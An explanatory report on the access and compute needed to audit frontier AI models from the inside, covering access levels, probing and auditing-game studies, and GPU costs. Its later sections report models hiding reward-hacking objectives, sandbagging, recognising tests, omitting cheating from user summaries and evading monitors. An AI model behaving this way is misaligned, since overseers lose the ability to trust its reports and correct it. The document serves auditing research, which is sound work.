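# Who can afford to look inside frontier AI models, and what access they need

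## What is inside a frontier model, and who can see it?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Much of it now studies large language models, and the stakes are highest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its results on a broad set of tests are no more than a year behind the best. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known families. To study such a model from the inside, a researcher needs machines that can run it and permission to record what happens inside it as it runs. Few people outside the companies that build these models have both.

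### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. GPT-2, a small transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, goes through the same basic steps as its much larger successors. An example in the documentation for NNsight, a free program for inspecting neural networks, runs GPT-2 on the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".

A program first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The eight words here become ten tokens because the program splits the uncommon name "Eiffel". The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of 768 numbers learned in training. These ten lists go into the first of the model's twelve layers.

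A layer is one round of computation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the tokens so far and adds the result to each token's list. A feed-forward block then works on each list separately and adds a result of its own:

list after the layer = list before it + attention result + feed-forward result

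The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. For this sentence, each layer of GPT-2 puts out 768 numbers for each of the 10 tokens, or 7,680 in total. That makes 92,160 across its twelve layers, not counting the intermediate values inside each layer. Large models produce far more. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 93 layers that each put out 7,168 numbers per token, or about 667,000 activations for a single token.

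Only the list at the last token, "of", decides the next word. Each position draws on itself and the positions before it, so the last one alone has the entire sentence behind it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model multiplies that list by a matrix and gets a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

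p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-2 continues the similar sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", according to the online tutorial *The Running Example*.

Researchers can also apply the final scoring step to the lists from earlier layers, a technique they call the logit lens. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* uses it to show how the prediction takes shape. A user who gets only the word "Paris" can't see these stages.

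### Weights, activations and gradients

The weights are the learned numbers that define the model: the embeddings and all the matrices that the layers multiply by. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. Anyone with a copy can run, study and alter the model.

Activations exist only for a particular text. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the activations from that point onwards but leaves the weights the same.

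A gradient measures how much a small change in an internal value would change the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe it as the sensitivity of a prediction to each part of the input. For example, a gradient can measure how strongly the score for "Paris" depends on the embedding of "Tower". Computing it requires working backwards through the layers after the ordinary forward run.

A researcher who has the weights and a machine to run them on can compute activations and gradients for any text. Activations for a thousand sentences do not let anyone run the model on another sentence, so a developer can share activations without handing over the weights. Researchers must request gradients separately because an ordinary chat service never runs the backward computation that produces them. Commercial interfaces return neither activations nor gradients, a limitation that Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus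 and colleagues (2024) criticize in *NNsight and NDIF*.

Permission to read activations is also separate from permission to change them. The GPT-2 demonstration needs both because it overwrites the first layer's output with zeros, then records the activations further along. It could not be run through an interface that only returned activations.

### What researchers do with the internals

To probe a model, researchers train a small classifier on its activations to detect one property, such as whether a reply is a lie. If the classifier works, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not use it to produce its output.

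To test whether particular activations cause an output, researchers change them during a run and compare the results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Forcing three neurons to a high value makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

Dictionary learning represents a model's activations as combinations of features, each of which ideally matches one recognisable concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them.

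Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the components that carry information from the input to a prediction. The logits are a sum to which each attention and feed-forward block contributes, so researchers can start there, measure each block's contribution, and trace it back.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives definitions that much later work cites. With black-box access, a person can send inputs to a model and examine the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as next-token probabilities. White-box access is full access to the system, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further).

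Other papers draw the boundaries differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights off its list of white-box methods. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating incidents, includes both the weights and the training data.

| Work | Grey-box access | White-box access | Training data |
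|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Some internals, such as embeddings, activations or token probabilities | Weights, activations, gradients, fine-tuning | Separate category |
| Charnock and colleagues | Logits, some activations, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a custom objective | Separate category |
| Brundage and colleagues | Chain of thought, logits, samples of internal logs | Weights, architecture, all internal components | Part of white-box access |
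| *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* | Deployment logs, system prompts, records of tool use | Weights, saved training checkpoints, training configuration | Part of white-box access |

Other papers define white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the weights, training procedure and source code, but usually not the training data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as a scale that starts with the output and logits, then adds one layer at a time from the last to the first. At the white-box end, an auditor can see all the internal representations but not the weights.

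Researchers disagree even about what counts as the lowest level of access. Charnock and colleagues classify the raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning text that a model writes before it answers, as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box.

Readers of an audit report therefore learn little from the phrase "white-box access" unless the auditor says whether it included the weights. For interpretability, the difference may matter less than it seems. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. According to their list of techniques, this permits everything that full white-box access does except copying the parameters, including gradient-based attacks, work on internal mechanisms and fine-tuning. This assumes an interface flexible enough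 to run whatever the auditor asks for, and Casper and colleagues call designing one an open research problem.

Access to training data, source code and documents is best treated separately from access to the model itself. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access and include hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training), deployment details and the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues use the term "model information" and add the safeguards around the model. Brundage and colleagues extend the list to board minutes, records of computing use and interviews with staff. Access to the model does not provide any of this, so an auditor who could see every activation still would not know which documents the developer filtered out of the training data, or which internal tests went badly.

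### Open-weight and closed models

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through an interface.

OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes openness as a spectrum, on which a developer may share a model's weights but little documentation, or attach a restrictive licence. Kimi K3 became an open-weight model on 27 July 2026, when Moonshot AI published its weights, as reported in Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Researchers who download the weights get white-box access in nearly every sense above, but they do not get the training data.

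### Who can see what today

Access depends on the person as well as the model. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) separates three choices that a developer makes: which parts of the model to open, what people may do with them, and who gets access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who typically gets which kind of access.

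Developers' own teams have white-box access and can consult the training data and the people who chose it. No outside group routinely gets nearly as much access.

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work in a developer's offices and on its systems under an agreement. Goyal and colleagues describe them as a small group with significant access, alongside a larger group of auditors who are more independent but see less. The agreement can strictly limit what embedded evaluators may do. For example, three researchers who worked inside OpenAI to investigate a break-in by its agents could not query the main model involved.

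Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme assigns grey-box or white-box access to government institutes and regulators, and grey-box access to trusted private auditors. This seems to be more access than they get to frontier models in practice. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that external evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought. They count the UK's AI Security Institute among these evaluators.

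University groups and independent researchers have black-box access to closed models, usually through the same paid interface as any customer. They have the same rights to open-weight models as a large laboratory does. A well-funded university group therefore differs from a researcher working alone mostly in its hardware.

### Cost and permission

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name two obstacles to research on large models, a lack of transparent access and a lack of computing resources. Either one can prevent a researcher from doing an experiment, but they have different remedies. With a closed model, the obstacle is permission. Even a university with plenty of GPUs, the processors that run AI models, would get only text and perhaps some token probabilities from the developer's interface.

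Researchers don't need permission to look inside a model with open weights, but they still have to cover the cost of running it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model with 530 billion parameters, or weights, which needs about a terabyte of GPU memory at two bytes per parameter. The high-end GPUs they mention hold 80 gigabytes each, so a researcher would need fourteen of them just to load the model.

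Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. Much more capable open-weight models were available by then. The team suspects that engineering and infrastructure difficulties kept researchers from using them, though a small model may have been enough for some of the questions.

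The survey dates from 2024, when the leading open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about seven times as many. Moonshot AI stores its weights in a compressed format that uses roughly half a byte for each, or about 1.4 terabytes in total. The download page lists a Dell data-centre server as compatible. Anyone may download the files, but a group with one 80-gigabyte GPU could fit less than 6% of the weights in its memory.

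## What does inside access reveal that testing from outside does not?

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read replies. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was not enough. Other researchers have since tested the claim by planting faults in models and checking who can find them.

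### The 2024 argument

A language model can receive far more texts than anyone could try, so auditors testing from outside have to guess which ones matter. They are likely to miss backdoors, for example, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

The results of outside testing also depend on which inputs the testers choose. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning stays biased. A developer who knows what the test contains can train the model to do well on those cases without fixing the flaw.

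Language models' explanations of their own decisions often do not match the computation behind them, so auditors cannot rely on asking a model why it gave an answer. Auditors without inside access also cannot examine a system's components separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter that screens what users type. When a black-box test finds a failure, it gives few clues to the cause, so the developer's main remedy is to train on the bad examples.

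An auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no number of harmless replies can prove that it doesn't. Casper and colleagues think a model's internals can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Without inside access, the auditor can only compare the model's replies to conservative and liberal users. An auditor who can see the activations can also train a classifier to tell from them which kind of user is present. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

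Inside access also allows stronger attacks. Gradients show which change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer, whereas an outside attacker must estimate this from many queries. An auditor can trigger failures by altering the activations directly, even when nobody has found a prompt that causes them. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer trained the model to suppress.

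Most of this shows that people with inside access can do more things to a model, but not how much more they find. One of the paper's own examples shows that attackers don't always need inside access to the model they target. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, began as gradient-based attacks on an open-weight model, which the attackers then reused on the closed one. The test for pandering may also be less informative than it seems. When a user states a political view, a capable model will usually represent it somewhere because it is in the text. The classifier would then detect the view, but the auditor would still not know whether the model uses it.

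### Three audit tasks, measured

Goyal and colleagues studied this question quantitatively in November 2026. They treated an audit as a prediction problem in which the auditor trains a small neural network, called a probe, to estimate the property of interest from what the auditor can see of the model. They varied three resources and measured how well the probe performed with each combination.

Access is measured layer by layer, from the output alone to the hidden layer nearest the input. Data is the number of queries or transcripts. Compute is measured by the number of parameters in the probe, which ranges from 500 to 200,000 depending on the task, and excludes the compute needed to run the audited model.

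The probe has one block for each level of access. Goyal and colleagues trained the first block on the output alone and froze it. They then added a block for the next level and a small component to combine the two, and continued this way through the remaining levels. They adjusted the width of the blocks to keep the total size within the budget, so that a probe with more access would not perform better just because it was larger. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds.

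The fairness task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data so that the gaps varied widely. Enlarging the probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

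In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the classifier's response to a different input. The substitute is the closest input that gets the opposite prediction with similar confidence, so the false response looks plausible. The probe must distinguish honest responses from swapped ones.

Goyal and colleagues scored this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the auditor's alarm threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

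The probe scored about 0.50 when it saw only the classifier's prediction, no matter how much data or compute it had. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it still carries details of the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

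The simulated developer passes on the real activations from the substituted input. A developer who faked activations to match the query would be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one output.

### Detecting lies

Lie detection is the task closest to the concerns about frontier models, and the only one of the three that uses language models. Goyal and colleagues audited four open-weight models, ranging from Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model to Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Their transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, the model is told either to be truthful or to deceive in a system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the conversation. A user then asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive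 and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With access to one hidden layer, the probe reached 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Without access to any hidden layers, it reached 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

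An auditor interested only in this sort of lie would therefore get nearly all the benefit from a single layer, but how much that layer helps varies between models. Using the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 to Gemma's score and 0.21 to Mistral's. Mistral's model was also the only one where deeper layers kept helping and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

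The gain of 0.13 is measured against a fairly weak baseline. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives a compressed count of the tokens in the question and the reply. It has no information about their order and cannot check whether the statement is true. A capable language model given the same transcript might do much better. Goyal and colleagues say their scores are lower bounds because other methods may get more out of the same resources.

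The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind used in training to 0.67 on three others. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer after the user reveals a harmful purpose. In the second, it makes false claims about itself. In the third, it picks a different answer under pressure than it does in neutral conditions. On this third kind, AUROC fell to 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than chance.

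More training data made these results slightly worse on average when the probe had access to hidden layers. For the lies told under pressure, more access also lowered scores, which were best with token probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies without being told to.

### A second look at fairness

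Goyal and colleagues found that fairness audits need little access, but this result depends on their setup, in which each classifier receives group membership as an explicit number. In ordinary text, a name, a hobby or an occupation can hint at gender or race, and those hints remain when an auditor swaps "he" for "she".

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the concept inside the model instead. They first find a direction v in the activations that corresponds to gender. They then remove whatever part of an applicant's activations h lies along that direction and put back a chosen amount λ:

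h′ = h − (part of h along v) + λv

If the model's decision changes with λ, it depends on gender. The team tested this on simulated court trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. They often found substantial bias where the standard test of swapping words in the prompt showed little or none.

To check that the bias was real, Cyberey and colleagues used a different black-box test, which changed the prompts in another way and also detected the bias. This supports their internal method, but also means that a better test from outside could have caught the problem. The method seems most useful here for showing auditors that their prompts have missed something.

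### Auditing games

So far the auditor has known what to look for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by unintended means, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an interface did not.

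The game's design cannot separate the effect of access to the weights from that of access to the training data, though the game is often cited in favour of inside access. A team can search training documents for odd material without looking at the model's activations. Only one team had to work through the interface, so its failure may also reflect skill or luck. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs neither weights nor training data. They had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to hide something in its replies may still reveal it when it writes as the user.

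*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game made by the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners. A model is sandbagging when it hides its true abilities during a test. A red team produced five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging.

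The blue team first spent 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes meant to detect deception from the activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the sandbaggers. Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The probes did better and gave the right signal on one sandbagger across many tests, but the planted habits also triggered them, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them.

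The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, and the team caught the one it had missed earlier. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team still got only two out of five correct.

Permission to train the models therefore helped more than permission to read their activations, and a developer could grant one without the other. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for some other reason, and that a single blue team can't give reliable rates.

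### Replacing the human auditors

Games with human teams are slow, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

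With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best results came from three tools that never touch the activations. Each one uses a second model to write many varied prompts:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The target continues raw text that has no chat format | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the opening words of the target's reply | 51.6% |

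White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The worst tool added a direction associated with honesty to the activations. The altered models admitted to faults they didn't have, the agent followed these false leads, and success fell to 22.3%.

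Whether white-box tools helped depended on the behaviour. One group of models was hostile to AI regulation, and the agent found this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with one version. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 of 16, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. With a prompting tool it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this, probably because most of them read the activations from 50 generic questions, in which nobody claimed to work there.

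*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tests models trained to keep a secret, such as a word they must not say. White-box tools did better than plain questioning, but on direct questions they did worse than other attacks. A model can refuse to answer without computing the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it.

These results are limited evidence for ordinary outside testing, because a normal chat window does not let the auditor write the first words of the model's reply or remove the chat format. That takes a more open interface, though not one that exposes activations. The agent also used its tools poorly, so a better investigator might get more from them. In one case the autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, a clear clue that the model faked its way past coding tests, but the agent still asked only general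 questions about puzzles.

### When the model explains itself

Auditors may not need access to a model's internals if the model explains its behaviour truthfully. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests when this is true. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, a model breaks a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to state their real rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false reason, such as the user's lack of authorisation.

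An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others, with or without the output of one interpretability tool. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much the tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

Here Y is the model's decision on a new input X, D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation reveals the rule, W adds nothing and the gain is zero.

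The experiment supported this. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that gradients identify the facts that drive the decision, while the other tools mostly reflect which facts are present in the input.

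The models had only two billion parameters and the rules were artificial, so the size of the gain may not carry over to frontier models. But an auditor with full access gained only a few points even in this favourable setting, where the rules were simple and the answer was known.

Planted faults are limited as evidence because, as *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds, interpretability results depend strongly on the training method used to plant them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent searched medical models for planted biases. All three white-box methods helped it find racial bias, but steering the activations made it worse at finding age bias. Outside testing worked better on models whose outputs discussed their bias more, with a correlation of 0.79. Nobody knows which planting method produces faults most like those that arise by accident in frontier models.

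### Models that recognise a test

Another argument for inside access is that the results of outside tests may be unreliable. A model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with real users. The auditor's transcripts would then show only how the model behaves when tested, and collecting more from the same test would not help.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that a third-party evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. The evaluator could see this problem in the model's text. If a model recognised a test without mentioning it, auditors could detect this only from its activations.

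Heidari and colleagues looked for such a gap in six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The prompts in each pair differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". For each layer they subtracted the activations a for one version from those for the other and averaged the results:

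v = (1/16) · Σ [ a(real user) − a(AI evaluator) ]

A new prompt's probe score is its position along this direction v. At the best layer of every model, the score separated real conversations from prompts in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of the 3,000 replies from each model showed no sign that it was aware of a test, according to another AI model that read them. The two measures also agreed little from prompt to prompt, with a correlation below 0.19.

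This may mean that the models recognise tests without saying so. The probe may instead be responding to style and subject, which differ between test questions and real conversations. For four of the six models, the probe's correlation with what the model wrote was no higher than for a random direction. But when the team pushed activations towards the "AI evaluator" side in some of the models, those models wrote more about being tested. So the direction has some influence on what a model writes about tests, even if it poorly predicts what the model will write on a given prompt.

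Researchers can confirm that a probe detects test awareness only if they already know when the model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a step towards this by training a model to print the section sign (§) whenever it recognises a test, and never to mention the test in words. Readers who haven't been told what the sign means can't interpret it, but researchers can use it as a label to check a probe against.

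### What the developers report

Developers discuss the problem in their system cards, the reports they publish on a model's tests at release. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analyses, including large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how the company searched the activations for unspoken awareness of tests, then suppressed that awareness and studied the effects.

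The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations could largely be used to tell tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour but considered the trend worth watching closely. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts its white-box analyses in the part on how far readers can rely on the alignment assessment.

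OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its evidence that the model is well aligned. The card tracks what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or monitored. The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at high effort.

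An outside evaluator without access to a model's activations can count how often its outputs mention being tested, but can't repeat Anthropic's search for test awareness that the outputs don't mention. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic's account of that search, which is meant to show whether the rest of the evidence is reliable.

### How much the written reasoning can show

The raw chain of thought may make much of this unnecessary. It is easier to read than activations and can reveal things that a model's answers leave out. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, often played down or omitted its cheating in the summaries it gave users while calling it cheating in its chain of thought. When the model continued an act of sabotage in tests, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it 76% of the time. An auditor could have caught this from the raw reasoning without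 access to activations, but not from the answers alone.

The evidence from chains of thought is getting weaker. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer security and safety restrictions than Sol overall. It still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

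A monitor can also watch only a model's actions, without reading its activations. Forkast reports that such monitors did better with Astra than with Sol. An outsider with a full log of what the model did could use this method, and it may be enough for flaws that show up in actions or ordinary answers.

The case for access to activations is strongest where a model's words and actions in a test may not be representative, as with sandbagging or unspoken awareness of being tested. Probes are also hardest to check in these cases, because they learn from labelled examples and nobody has a collection of labelled lies that a frontier model told for its own reasons. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 in Goyal and colleagues' experiment shows how poorly a probe trained on substitute examples can perform. An auditor who receives only a finished probe, or one batch of recorded activations, is unlikely to notice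 such a failure. The auditor needs to run the model on new cases, compare the probe with other evidence, and sometimes change the activations or train the model further to see what happens.

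## What does it take to run a very large model and record its activations?

Anyone who wants to run new cases through a model first needs enough GPU memory to hold its weights. Ordinary memory and disks are cheaper, but fetching the weights from them for every token would make a large model extremely slow. The amount is simple to work out:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

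Researchers can avoid the expense by studying a smaller model, but it may not behave the same way. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a free tool for recording activations, cites research that found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, but not in smaller models.

### Fitting the weights into memory

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good example because its design is public and fairly conventional. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 126 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers per token (the model's width). Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) each.

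A standard AI server holds eight GPUs. Eight Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, provide 640 gigabytes, which is too little for Llama. Eight of the later H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, provide 1,128 gigabytes, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre. Llama fits on these with 318 gigabytes to spare.

Some of the spare memory goes to the key-value cache. For every token so far, each attention block keeps two sets of numbers, the keys and values, that it will need when it processes later tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 8 key-value heads per layer, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the size of each head as 128 numbers. The cache for one token is therefore:

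2 × 8 × 128 numbers × 126 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 megabytes

A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, needs about 66 gigabytes of memory, so the server has room for four such texts at once. Recorded activations also take up this spare memory until the software moves them elsewhere.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses every parameter to process every token. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In 92 of its 93 layers, smaller blocks called experts replace the single feed-forward block. For each token, a component called the router scores 896 experts and picks 16. Two more experts process every token. According to Moonshot AI, each token therefore passes through only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%.

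This saves much computation but no memory. The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so nobody knows in advance which ones a text will use, and all of them have to be kept in memory.

The design also means that studying an individual expert takes a lot of computation. If the router spreads its choices evenly, each expert processes one token in 56, so a researcher would have to run about 56 million tokens through the model to observe one expert processing a million.

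The cloud company Hyperstack measured Kimi K3's files at 1,561 gigabytes. They would take up about 1,400 gigabytes if every parameter were stored in 4 bits, but Runpod, another cloud company, explains that only the experts chosen by the router use that format. The attention blocks, the embeddings and some other parts stay at 16 bits.

That is too much for one server of H200s. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355Xs. vLLM's site also has a recipe for running Moonshot AI's model that includes a command for two H200 servers. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, although the official instructions did not list that GPU. The model was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started.

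Trillion-parameter models are easier to run. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Discoverer's guide describes running a later version, Kimi K2.5, on a single server with eight H200s.

### What the GPUs cost to rent

A GPU-hour (one GPU rented for one hour) has no single market price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two H100 prices for the same week of October, a lower one from completed rentals at neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs) and a higher one from advertised rates. Amazon charges considerably more for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The prices for newer GPUs come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price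 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| GPU | Kind of price | Date | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Completed neocloud rentals | October 2026 | 2.74 |
| H100 | Median advertised rate | October 2026 | 3.53 |
| H100 | Amazon, reserved and prepaid | October 2026 | 5.97 |
| B200 | Implied rental price | November 2026 | 9.52 |
| B300 | Implied rental price | November 2026 | 10.85 |

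At these prices, eight B300s for Kimi K3 cost about $87 an hour. Thirty-two H100s at $2.74 each cost about $88 an hour, though Hyperstack charged $64 for that many in July. Sixteen H100s, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, cost about $44 an hour.

Rented GPUs cost money even when they are idle. A researcher who spends eight hours debugging code with Kimi K3 loaded on eight B300s pays about $690, even if the model processes only a few pages of text.

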